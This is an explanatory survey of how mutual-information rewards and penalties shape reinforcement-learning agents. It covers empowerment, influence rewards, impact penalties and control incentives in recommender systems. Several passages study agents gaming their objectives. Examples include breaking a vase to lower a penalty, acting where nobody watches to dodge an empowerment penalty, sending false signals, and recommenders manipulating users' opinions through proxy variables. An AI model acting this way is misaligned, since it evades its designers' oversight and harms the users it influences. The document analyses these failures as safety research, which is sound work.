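In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a high reward. Some researchers use mutual information as the reward so that they don't have to write a new one for every task. But the agent can earn this reward from any dependence between its actions and the outcomes, whether or not the actions influence the outcomes. For example, if the reward is the mutual information between the shutters and the rain, an agent that controls the shutters can't affect the rain but can still earn the maximum by following a perfect forecast.

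### The most an agent could do

Empowerment avoids this problem in principle. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed it as a goal for agents that have no particular task. For an agent in a given situation, the calculation has four steps:

1. List every sequence of n actions that the agent could carry out.
2. For each sequence, find the probabilities of what the agent's sensors will read after the last action.
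3. Choose how often each sequence occurs, and calculate the mutual information between the sequence and the final reading.
4. Adjust those frequencies until the mutual information is as large as possible. The maximum is the n-step empowerment.

If each action sequence always produces the same result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can produce. In one of Klyubin and colleagues' examples, an agent on a grid can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring cells. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits. A fixed box nearby blocks some paths and can lower this to 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push and see raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the same moves now produce many combinations of the agent's position and the box's. If the agent can push the box but not see it, its empowerment is 5.93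 bits everywhere, because empowerment counts only the influence that reaches the agent's own sensors.

The calculation uses whole sequences because looking at single actions can miss influence. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes an agent that chooses 0 or 1 twice and then learns whether its two choices differed. If it chooses at random, neither choice alone carries information about the final reading, but the pair carries 1 bit, as with the two switches on the staircase.

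A common cause cannot contribute to empowerment because the agent in the calculation does not choose its action sequence in response to anything. Klyubin and colleagues draw the causal graph with no arrows into the actions and describe this as an agent with "free will". The probabilities in step 2 are therefore those that interventions would give, and the shutters have zero empowerment over the rain. Getting this result reliably requires correct probabilities in step 2, and records of the forecast policy alone are not enough to estimate them.

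Since empowerment is a maximum, it depends on what the agent could do in a situation, regardless of what it does. The agent can increase it only by moving to a situation with more options. If the agent can see the weather, its empowerment over the room is 1 bit when it rains and 0 when it does not, so an agent rewarded for empowerment would prefer rain.

### Paying for actual behaviour

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length, so practical systems often reward the mutual information of the agent's actual behaviour instead. Belikov calls this on-policy empowerment. It can never exceed the empowerment of the situation. One version of the reward is

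log₂ q(a|s,s′) − log₂ π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability with which the agent chose action a in situation s, and q is a second network's estimate of the probability of that action, given the situations before and after it. The reward is high for actions that were hard to predict beforehand but are easy to identify afterwards. On average it is at most I(A;S′|S=s), where S′ is the next situation.

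The table shows how many bits the agent would receive for the shutters under different rewards. The forecast is perfect. In the middle column, the agent follows it 80% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin.

| Reward | Always follows the forecast | Acts at random 20% of the time | Always tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information shared with rain | 1 | 0.53 | 0 |
| The same, given the forecast | 0 | 0 | 0 |
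| Information shared with dryness | 0 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| The same, given the forecast | 0 | 0.23 | 0.5 |

Conditioning on the forecast removes the reward for rain under every policy. The 0.23 bits for dryness reflect real influence, because on rainy days the agent leaves the shutters open one time in ten, and whether the room stays dry on those days depends on the agent's action.

Conditioning removes the false credit for rain, but the last row also shows that the agent would learn to leave the shutters open on half of the rainy days, because that gives it the highest reward, half a bit. It would get no reward for always keeping the room dry.

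Belikov gives a similar case with longer sequences. At each step, a dealer places a random card, red or black, on a stack, and a robot waves left for red and right for black. After k cards, the stack and the waves share k bits of mutual information because each wave can be worked out from its card, although waving doesn't affect the cards. A reward based on this total rewards the robot for copying the cards' colors.

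An alternative reward counts only how unpredictable each action is given what the robot has just seen. Copying a card then earns nothing. This reward is not a mutual information, and it can be negative. If the dealer takes each card away after showing it, nobody can recover the robot's action later, and the robot loses one bit of reward by copying. But a robot with a notebook can earn the maximum by filling it with random symbols.

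### Information in two directions

Klyubin and colleagues' agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance, but most agents respond to what they observe along the way. Capdepuy extended empowerment to such agents in 2011. Ordinary mutual information would reward them for copying their observations into their actions, so Capdepuy replaced it with directed information from actions to observations, maximised over all policies.

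Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, build on this definition. They use a conservation law that James Massey and Peter Massey proved in 2005:

I(A;O) = I(A→O) + I(O→A).

Here A and O are the whole sequences of actions and observations. The first term on the right is the directed information from actions to observations, and the second is the directed information from observations to actions.

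For example, the agent that acts at random 20% of the time observes the forecast, sets the shutters, and then observes the room. The shutters and the two observations share about 0.77 bits in total, of which 0.53 bits run from the forecast to the shutters and 0.23 bits run from the shutters to the room. (The parts add up to 0.77 before rounding.) Under the forecast policy, the total is 1 bit, all of it from the forecast to the shutters.

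Abel and colleagues call the influence of observations on actions the agent's plasticity. An agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, because the definitions are symmetric between agent and environment. When two people play poker, each is the other's environment, so the first player's plasticity is the second player's empowerment. They also extend the law to any two stretches of time, so one can ask, for example, how this morning's actions affected this afternoon's observations.

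The law implies a trade-off between plasticity and empowerment, because over the same actions and observations they cannot add up to more information than the sequences can hold. The position of the shutters holds 1 bit, so an agent that uses the whole bit to track the forecast cannot also vary the room independently of it. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can learn the most there. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely.

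Directed information handles confounding here because Abel and colleagues define an agent so that its actions depend only on its recorded history and on chance. If the agent also responded to clouds that were not recorded, directed information would again be misread as the agent's influence on the rain.

### Choosing among policies at random

Choosing randomly among whole policies removes the confounding even if the agent responds to things that nobody records. Before the agent starts, many recent systems randomly draw a number, called a skill, that determines which policy the agent follows. The reward is the mutual information between the skill and the states the agent reaches later.

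Suppose an agent picks at random between two equally likely skills. With the first, it closes the shutters when rain is coming and opens them otherwise. With the second, it does the reverse. Both skills respond to the weather, but the choice between them doesn't depend on it, so the skill shares no information with rain. The skill does share 0.31 bits with the state of the room, because the first skill always keeps the room dry and the second lets the rain in whenever it rains. Keeping the room dry now earns part of the reward because it is one of two behaviors that can be told apart.

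*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) studies what networks learn from this kind of reward. A network has to infer the skill from the agent's starting state and a later state. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the best skills and the network's internal descriptions of states can ignore features irrelevant to control, such as the colour of a maze's walls.

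They argue that an agent needs to collect its own data to get this benefit. Earlier methods trained a network to guess the action from the states before and after it, but they ignore irrelevant features only if the policy that produced the data also ignored them. In data from the forecast policy, the weather would perfectly predict the position of the shutters, so training would encourage the network to track the weather.

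### Influence on other agents

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward agents for influencing one another. Let a be the first agent's action, b the second agent's action, and s what the second agent sees. The first agent's reward for taking action a is

Σ p(b|a,s) log₂ [ p(b|a,s) / Σ p(a′|s) p(b|a′,s) ],

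where the outer sum runs over the second agent's actions and the inner sum over everything the first agent might have done instead. The reward measures how far the second agent's plans differ from what they would be, on average, if the first agent had chosen again. Averaged over the first agent's actions, it equals I(A;B|S). If there are several other agents, the first agent's rewards for influencing each of them are added together.

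Suppose the second agent walks north with probability 0.8 if the first agent moves and 0.2 if it stands still. If the first agent moves half the time, each choice earns 0.28 bits. If it moves only one time in ten, moving earns 0.92 bits and standing still earns 0.01, for an average of 0.10. A rare action can earn a large reward when the agent takes it, but the average reward is higher when both actions are common.

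Two agents that see the same apple may both run towards it without influencing each other. To exclude such common causes, Jaques and colleagues hold fixed what the second agent sees and its network's internal memory, and change only the first agent's action. Since they built both agents, they can record every input to the second agent's network and run the network again with a different action from the first agent. In this version, the influencing agents must act first so that influence runs in one direction.

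In another version, each agent learns a model of the others by watching them, and uses it to estimate what they would have done if it had acted differently. No agent needs access to another's network, but the reward is only as accurate as the model. Jaques and colleagues argue from the causal graph that conditioning on the first agent's view is enough to block confounding. The agent has access to what its choice was based on, just as the football player knows their own health.

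The influence reward was tested in two simulated games in which agents collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river, and in Harvest, agents can ruin the supply by picking too fast. Groups with the influence reward collected more apples than groups without it. In Harvest, the comparison agents hardly learned. Letting agents see each other's actions without rewarding influence helped less, so the extra information alone does not explain the gain. The results come from five runs of each method, using the best settings found for it.

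In a second experiment, the agents could send each other messages. In Cleanup, the messages worked best when the agents learned them from the influence reward alone, with no reward for apples. Agents whose actions responded more to messages tended to collect more apples, with a correlation over 100 runs of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

One agent in Cleanup gained influence by making its movements informative. While the other agents wandered about waiting for apples, it stood still unless it was going after one. When it moved, another agent that couldn't see the apple could infer that there was one and change its plans.

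The apple caused the purple agent's movement, not the reverse, and the movement was worth watching because it depended on the apple. But the movement did influence the yellow agent, which would have reacted the same way to a false signal. Jaques and colleagues suggest that agents who meet repeatedly do not benefit from lying, because their listeners would stop responding, but they note that this may not hold when agents meet only once.

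The reward does not depend on whether the influence helps anyone. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence another uncooperatively, for example by getting in its way. They also describe earlier work by Guckelsberger and colleagues on computer-game opponents that maximised the information between their own actions and the player's next state. These opponents mostly stayed close to the player.

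### Empowerment from recorded behaviour

All of these rewards require an agent that can act while it learns. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) try to estimate empowerment from existing recordings instead. They distinguish effective empowerment, the mutual information under a particular policy, from potential empowerment, the maximum over policies. Three of the four older methods they adapt for comparison measure the information between recorded actions and later states, so their results depend on the policy that produced the recordings.

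Their own method uses the recordings to learn where each action leads. It then searches for 50 skills whose future states would be as easy to tell apart as possible. In a simulated arena with a four-legged robot and a ball, the estimate is highest next to the ball, where the robot can dribble it, kick it or walk away. When used to guide exploration, the estimate improved learning in five of nine combinations of task and dataset and made little difference in the others.

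The method includes a penalty for straying from the recorded behaviour. When Garg and colleagues made the penalty ten times stronger on one dataset, the estimate of the robot's control dropped sharply at the ball's location, even though the robot had as much control as before. Almost every recording near the ball showed the robot dribbling, so the skills all learned to dribble and became impossible to tell apart.

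Searching over policies corrects for the recorded agent's habits, but not for hidden common causes. Suppose the recordings show the shutters and the rain but not the forecast. A model trained on them would predict rain whenever the shutters close. Two skills, "open" and "close", would appear to determine the weather, and the estimated potential empowerment over rain would be 1 bit. Drawing skills at random prevents this error only if the agent carries them out in the real world.

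*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates effective empowerment for language models that act through text. This is I(A;S′|S), averaged over the states the agent visits, where S′ is the state a random number of steps later. Counting fails because the same state can have many descriptions, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2". The paper's program, EELMA, converts descriptions into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. It then trains one network to predict later observations from the current one, and another that also uses the action, and measures how much the action improves the prediction.

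They tested it on text versions of a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, using two models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.80 and 0.94 with directly calculated values. Across these games and more realistic web and tool-use tasks, agents with higher effective empowerment tended to perform better.

The agents' goals complicate the causal interpretation. Song and colleagues gave the agents in the games random goals, which the estimator does not use. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and has to reach the left or right end, with equal probability. Its first step is always towards its goal and it always gets there, so its first step and final position share 1 bit. The goal is a common cause of both. If somebody forced the first step the wrong way, the agent would turn round and finish in the same place.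 The shared bit therefore measures how reliably the agent reaches its goals, not how much the first step influences the final position. That reliability is useful to know and may partly explain the correlation with performance.

### Knowing what one can control

In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) propose that people learn about causes partly by seeking empowerment. They cite older experiments in which researchers tied a baby's foot to a mobile with a ribbon. Three-month-old babies kicked to move the mobile, and a 2023 study found that babies alternated between kicking and lying still. Alternating makes sense as a way to find out what kicking does, but the mobile moves less than it would if the babies kept kicking.

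Yiu and colleagues showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three imaginary machines, each with a large, a medium and a small slot. Each machine turned a star placed in a slot into another star. The first machine always made the same size of star. In the second, the slot's size determined the new star's size. The third produced sizes at random. If somebody uses the slots equally often, the slot and the new star's size share log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of mutual information in the second machine and none in the others.

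Each machine then gained an extra-small slot, and participants had to make an extra-small star. The right choice was the new slot on the second machine, and 46% of children and 81% of adults chose it. When asked which machine they would keep for making new things, 49% of children and 75% of adults picked the second. When asked which they would keep to play with, only 31% of children and 59% of adults picked it, and the children's choices were spread about evenly among the three machines. A preference for mutual information therefore better explains participants' choices for making things than their choices for play.

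In a second study, each machine had one feature that the slot controlled and another that varied at random. When asked which machine they would keep to make things bigger, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the one whose slot controlled size.

Neither study tests whether people mistake a common cause for influence, since nothing hidden affected both the choice of slot and the star. An earlier experiment that Yiu and colleagues describe comes closer to testing this. Two-year-olds watched a toy car hit a block, which turned on a light. When asked to make the light come on, those who had seen a hand push the car pushed it themselves. Those who had seen the car move by itself did not, although they looked towards the light in expectation. Children seem to start drawing causal conclusions from people's actions earlier than from correlations between other events.

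Yiu and colleagues also make the stronger claim that an accurate causal model necessarily increases empowerment and that gaining empowerment makes the model more accurate. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) gives simple counterexamples to any general equivalence between knowledge and empowerment. An agent can observe a hidden quantity perfectly and still have zero empowerment because its actions have no effect. Another agent, able to set m switches unrelated to the hidden quantity, has m bits of empowerment over the switches but learns nothing about the quantity.

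Knowledge can still increase the control an agent believes it has. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call this perceived control subjective empowerment and define it as the channel capacity calculated from the agent's own beliefs about what its actions do. Objective empowerment is the same capacity calculated from the real probabilities. They use "true empowerment" for what the agent can actually do given its errors and preferences, but they have no working definition of it.

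A T-shaped maze illustrates subjective empowerment. One arm contains cheese and the other an electric shock, and the agent does not know which is which. It can go left, go right, or look at a cue that shows where the cheese is. At first, left and right both offer an even chance of cheese, so the agent can distinguish only two options, entering an arm or looking at the cue, and has 1 bit of subjective empowerment. After looking at the cue, it expects a different result from each of its three actions, and its subjective empowerment rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If it enters an arm instead, it is trapped there, and its empowerment is 0.

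The gain comes entirely from what the agent has learned, since looking at the cue does not move the cheese. For somebody who already knew where the cheese was, the three actions would have had three different results from the start.

False beliefs can also raise subjective empowerment. An agent that learned while setting its shutters by the forecast might believe that the shutters control the rain, and would then have 1 bit of subjective empowerment over the weather. It would discover the mistake if it closed the shutters at random for a few days.

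Preferences have the opposite effect if one calculates the mutual information only over actions the agent would choose. Wilson and colleagues call this smaller quantity actual empowerment, and give the example of a footballer in front of an open goal, who could send the ball anywhere but will certainly shoot. An agent in the maze that always wants cheese has zero actual empowerment throughout, because its preferences determine every choice.

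### Influence that nobody wanted

Even a correct measure of influence can reward useless behaviour. Belikov warns that an agent might spend all its time on a switch with many settings, because the results are varied and easy to control. As one remedy, Belikov proposes giving the agent a limited supply of energy. When the energy runs low, the agent's movements become unreliable, its empowerment falls, and it has to leave the switch and recharge.

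Other agents can disturb this behaviour, but they can also make it easier. Suppose two agents take turns sending messages from an alphabet of 16 symbols, and each always gives the same reply to the same symbol. If they choose their messages at random, each can control the next reply completely and earns log₂ 16 = 4 bits per exchange, even if the messages aren't about anything.

In a web forum discussion about machines that take instructions, one participant recommended rewarding a machine when the user's commands carry information about its actions, and its actions carry information about changes in the world. Another participant objected that the change need not be the one the user asked for. If the user enters 1 to turn a light on and 0 to turn it off, the machine could instead place a coin heads up or tails up. The coin would show which number the user entered, but the light would not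 change. The mutual information is also the same whether the machine consistently does what the user asks or the opposite.

Somebody familiar with the scheme replied that it includes another term, the mutual information between the present state of the world and the command, which is meant to make the machine's responses intuitive. This could help if people give less consistent commands to a machine that confuses them. But if this term and the information between the command and the next state count equally, they add up to the information the command shares with the states before and after it. If a user asks for light exactly when the room is dark, which is half the time, the command already shares 1 bit with the present state, the most a yes/no command can carry. The machine would then get the maximum reward whatever it did with the coin.

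## Penalising mutual information to limit influence

Other researchers have penalised mutual information instead of rewarding it, so that an agent will leave parts of its world alone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) discusses a penalty on empowerment, the maximum possible mutual information between an agent's actions and later states. Its example is a cleaning robot that brings a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. Even if the robot has no plan to use the water there, its designers would prefer that it never be in a position to spill it. An agent locked in a small room gains empowerment when it gets the key, so the penalty would discourage it from collecting keys.

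They also explain why the penalty would not work as it stands. Suppose an agent can either press a button that cuts the power to a million homes or leave it alone. A choice between two actions carries at most 1 bit, however many homes lose power. But if a bystander writes down everything the agent does, and the agent makes ten moves with 16 options each time, its empowerment over the notebook is 10 × log₂ 16 = 40 bits. The penalty for the harmless notebook is therefore 40 times the penalty for the button. The agent could avoid the notebook penalty by working where nobody can watch, and few designers would want to encourage that.

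The penalty can also lead an agent to cause damage. While a vase is intact, the agent can choose whether to break it, so its empowerment over the vase is 1 bit. Once the vase is broken, that choice is gone and the empowerment is 0. An agent penalised for its empowerment at every step would therefore reduce its total penalty by breaking the vase at once. Amodei and colleagues still find it encouraging that a simple measure captures a very general notion of influence, and they leave better variants to future research.

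*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) proposes minimising only the irreversible or "destructive" part of empowerment. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) considers rewarding empowerment instead, since irreversible damage closes off options, but warns that the agent would then interfere with events around it to keep its options open. Penalising only a loss of empowerment relative to a baseline might avoid this, but it would miss some side effects. For instance, an agent that breaks a vase and picks up a hammer may lose one option and gain another, so its empowerment may not fall overall.

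*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) objects that empowerment can change abruptly with the number of future steps included in the calculation. If a control room is six steps away, what the agent could do there affects its six-step empowerment but not its five-step empowerment. The paper's alternative, attainable utility preservation, is meant to limit changes in the agent's ability to pursue the correct goal, even though the designers have not managed to write that goal down.

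### Charging for actual behaviour

A designer could instead penalise I(A;O), the information that the agent's actual actions carry about an outcome it should leave alone. Suppose the designer wants the agent that controls the shutters to leave both the room and the rain as they would be with the shutters open. The table compares the penalties, in bits, with how often the agent changes the room.

| Policy | Penalty for the room | Penalty for the rain | Days on which the room is changed |
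|---|---|---|---|
| Always open | 0 | 0 | None |
| Always closed | 0 | 0 | Half |
| Follow a perfect forecast | 0 | 1 | Half |
| Toss a coin | 0.31 | 0 | A quarter |

The two policies that change the room most incur no penalty. One always takes the same action and the other keeps the outcome constant, so the mutual information between actions and outcomes is zero in both cases. Conditioning it on the weather doesn't help, because an agent could avoid that penalty too by not acting at random, and a fully trained agent often has no reason to act at random.

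The penalty can even encourage tighter control, since a better thermostat's actions share less information with the temperature. This is more worrying when the regulator is a website's recommender system. Suppose half the users would otherwise end up supporting a proposal and half opposing it, but the system picks posts for each user so that everybody ends up supporting it. The final opinion never varies, so I(A;O) = 0, although the system has changed the opinions of half its users.

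Meanwhile, the forecast policy is penalised for a full bit of mutual information with rain that it only predicts. A recommender that changed nobody's mind would also be penalised. If half the users like cats and half like pandas, and the system picks the right animal nine times in ten, its posts have 0.53 bits of mutual information with what users like afterwards. It would have to recommend animals at random to avoid the penalty.

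Replacing I(A;O) with a causal measure solves only part of this. Information flow is zero for the rain under every policy, but it is also zero for the room if the shutters are always closed. Channel capacity for the room is the same under all four policies, so penalising it gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another. The agent could reduce that penalty only by changing the window, for example by boarding it up, which is the same as the vase problem.

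Penalties on mutual information do work for purposes other than limiting an agent's influence on the world. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts β × I(A;S) from the reward, where A is the action, S is the state and β sets the weight of the penalty. This models an agent with limited resources, which responds to differences between states only when the extra reward outweighs the penalty. The penalty limits how much the state affects the agent's actions.

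In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an attacker disrupts a team by minimising the conditional mutual information between two groups of agents, partly by masking what one group observes. The paper treats this information as influence, but part of it measures coordination, because it links the groups' simultaneous actions, which cannot affect each other.

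*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) penalises the mutual information between language-model agents' outputs and sensitive data. This is the right quantity to penalise because the harm is the leak itself. If somebody can infer a patient's diagnosis from an output, the diagnosis has leaked, however the two came to be correlated.

### Removing the reason to influence something

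Another approach changes what the agent is trying to achieve, so that influencing the protected variable no longer helps. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a causal graph that marks the agent's decision D and the quantity U that it maximises. Suppose the agent already acts optimally. For any other variable X, let X_d be the value X would have had if the agent had chosen d instead. Let U(X_d) be the agent's reward if X took that value while everything else still followed from the agent's real choice. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy and given what the agent has observed, some alternative d gives

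average of U(X_d) ≠ average of U.

In other words, the agent's reward depends on its effect on X. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows runs from D through X to U. Such a chain shows only that the incentive is possible, so the agent may still lack it.

In their main example, a system chooses posts to show a user and maximises clicks:

original opinions → influenced opinions → clicks,

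posts → influenced opinions → clicks,

posts → clicks.

The system also uses a model of the user's original opinions to choose posts. The influenced opinions lie on a chain from posts to clicks, so the system may have an incentive to control them. For example, it might stir up strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict. The system would also benefit if the original opinions were different, but it has no control incentive on them because no arrow leads from the posts to them.

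Everitt and colleagues' remedy is to reward the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separately trained model predicts them from the user's original opinions:

posts → predicted clicks ← model of original opinions,

posts → influenced opinions.

The posts still affect the user's opinions, but the opinions no longer affect the reward.

Koen Holtman, who designs agents of a similar kind, gives an example with numbers in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives*, a forum post from 2021. A system lines up five posts, and the user leaves at the first one they do not click. The user clicks a cat post with probability 0.5 and a panda post with probability 0.4. But clicking one panda post makes the user so fond of pandas that they will click every later one. The expected numbers of clicks are:

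| Sequence | Real clicks | Clicks predicted from original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A system that maximises real clicks shows pandas. It has an instrumental control incentive on opinions, because average clicks would fall from 2.00 to 0.66 if the user saw those panda posts but kept the opinions they would have had after cat posts. A system that maximises predicted clicks shows cats.

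The prediction must not include the effects of changed opinions. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of this work, suggests using a model that treats posts as independent, or one trained by showing each user a single post. Holtman replies that independence is unrealistic and that one post per user would leave very little training data. With a model built from pooled click records, it would also be hard to separate a user's original opinions from those the posts produced.

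### The sword and the mace

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argue that the remedy can fail even when the graph is right. They consider a mobile game in which a system chooses an opponent for each new player and maximises what the player then spends. A player who loses to a stronger opponent with an expensive weapon may conclude that the weapon made the difference and buy one. To remove the incentive to exploit this, the designers score each match by what the player would spend with their original ranking of the weapons. But the match affects spending in two ways:

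opponent → ranking of weapons → spending,

opponent → knowledge of the game → spending.

Suppose first that the opponent carries either a longsword or a Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword of Doom, which is flashier and more expensive but no better in play. The player learns the same thing about the game from either match, that swords are useful, but only the flashy sword changes the player's ranking. With the original ranking restored, the player values the swords equally and is predicted to buy the cheaper one after either match. The system therefore neither gains nor loses by showing off the expensive sword, and Armstrong and Gorman note that such methods often still permit the bad policy.

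Now replace the flashy sword with a Flaming Poisoning Raging Mace of Doom. It is still no better than the longsword, but players use it differently. Somebody who loses to it starts learning how to fight with a mace as well as overrating maces. With a price of $2 for the longsword and $10 for the mace, the system's records contain the first two rows of this table, but the score for the mace match depends on the third:

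| Case | Ranking | Skill | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent has the longsword | Original | Sword | $2 |
| Opponent has the mace | Favours the mace | Mace | $10 |
| Mace match with the ranking restored | Original | Mace | Never observed |

A learned model might predict spending from the ranking. It would then predict $2 in the third case, and the safeguard would work. But a model that predicts spending from skill fits the records just as well. It would predict $10, and the system would keep pushing the mace as if its objective had not changed. If the system uses each opponent half the time, ranking and skill share 1 bit of mutual information, so each is a perfect proxy for the other. The records of the forecast policy had the same kind of gap.

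More data would include a few players who saw the mace and kept their original ranking, but those players may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' strength and buys the mace for its looks. If nine in ten of these players were such artists and the rest bought the longsword, the predicted spending would be 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $2 = $9.20. The system would then show the mace to everybody because of a few artists' purchases. Armstrong and Gorman expect the manipulation to persist or the system's behaviour to become unpredictable when the protected variable shares information with another route to the reward.

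Tom Everitt replied that the lack of a control incentive was never a guarantee against influence. A system can still affect a variable as a side effect of pursuing its real objective, especially if the variable and the reward are dependent. Control incentives identify the system's instrumental goals, and Everitt and colleagues had added "instrumental" to the term to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. Everitt agreed that this point might have subtleties.

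Armstrong's answer is stronger for the mace. Everitt's theorem is true but applies to a system that maximises the quantity in the graph. A system that credits skill with the effect of the ranking maximises a different quantity, and its score still rises when it manipulates players. Carey and colleagues had themselves warned that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if variables act as "proxies" for one another.

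The designers could supply the missing case with an experiment, in which they teach some players to use the mace in a tutorial, without making them lose to it, and see what they buy. Holtman suggests restoring the player's original skill as well as their ranking. Each further variable that the designers restore weakens the system's ability to raise spending, and Holtman observes that choosing opponents at random would achieve the same result more simply. Armstrong and Gorman point to another construction, in which the imagined change concerns a random future event. Nothing the system does now shares information with that event, so no proxy for it exists yet.

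### Ignoring some of the effects

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend the method to agents that make many decisions, and state what else has to be true for it to be safe. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, as political beliefs may be. An agent with a path-specific objective chooses its action a to maximise

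U(a, Z_b),

where Z_b is how the delicate part would develop if the agent took a default action b instead. The agent gets credit for what its action achieves by other routes and none for what it achieves through Z. Designers can estimate Z_b by simulating a trusted policy, by using a rule for how Z normally changes, or by holding Z at its present value. The recommender that used original opinions is an example of the last option.

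In a small test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent that evaluates its options with the person's position held fixed expects no points from the short way, so it takes the long one. If it pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short way, because it now holds the person's position fixed in the river. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, since the agent responds to changes without trying to cause them.

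Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if Z is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at Z are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right way and in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They relate stability to Armstrong and Gorman's objection. If the posts that interest a user most also happen to radicalise people, a recommender will radicalise people even with no incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues suggest examining the mutual information between the delicate variable and the reward to find such cases.

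Their second experiment, a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, shows the problem. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in whatever they are shown. Path-specific objectives did not meaningfully reduce accuracy, and they slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeated the same topics.

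The objective is also hard to measure. It requires the clicks of somebody who has seen the chosen posts but holds the opinions they would have had without seeing them, and nobody can be in both situations. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot determine these effects beyond a single step without further assumptions, although a simulation can. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) cites work by Carroll and colleagues that, under one such set of assumptions, infers a user's hidden opinions from gradual changes in behaviour.

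Researchers have since used control incentives to analyse other training methods. *MONA* (2025) uses Everitt and colleagues' criterion to prove that its agent, which does not optimise over later steps, has control incentives on its present state and rewards but not on later states and rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learner has control incentives on all its later states and rewards.

Such results depend on what counts as the agent. Carey describes a program that estimates the future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the whole program is the agent, it has a control incentive on the next state. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, the next state is a side effect, because the estimate doesn't depend on which state follows. The program behaves the same way under either description, and its influence on the next state may be just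 as finely tuned to its goal.

### Penalising change

Removing an incentive does not prevent side effects, so Carey defines a broader "impact incentive". It exists if every optimal policy moves a variable more than a chosen distance from where a baseline policy would leave it. A graph allows an impact incentive whenever the decision affects both the variable and the reward, even by separate paths. Designers can limit the impact by penalising the distance from the baseline. This gives the agent a control incentive on the variable, because it now gains by keeping the variable near the baseline.

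Whether that is desirable depends on the worry. If the worry is that a recommender will manipulate its users, Carey prefers a path-specific objective, which leaves users free to discover new interests. A penalty on change is more suitable if the worry is that other people's content will push users towards extremism, because designers may want the recommender to counteract this.

For the distance, Carey suggests the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcome probabilities under the agent's policy and those under the baseline policy, which experiments can measure. In the recommender example, every user ended up supporting the proposal, but only half would have done so without the recommender, so the distance is log₂(1/½) = 1 bit, whereas the penalty on I(A;O) was zero. The distance is also 1 bit for the room when the agent always closes the shutters and the baseline is always leaving them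 open. For the rain, the distance is zero when the agent follows the forecast.

But this distance compares whole populations. If the recommender reversed every user's opinion of the proposal, half the users would still support it and the distance would be zero. Designers could detect the change by comparing users who began with the same opinion, if they had recorded those opinions before the recommender started running.
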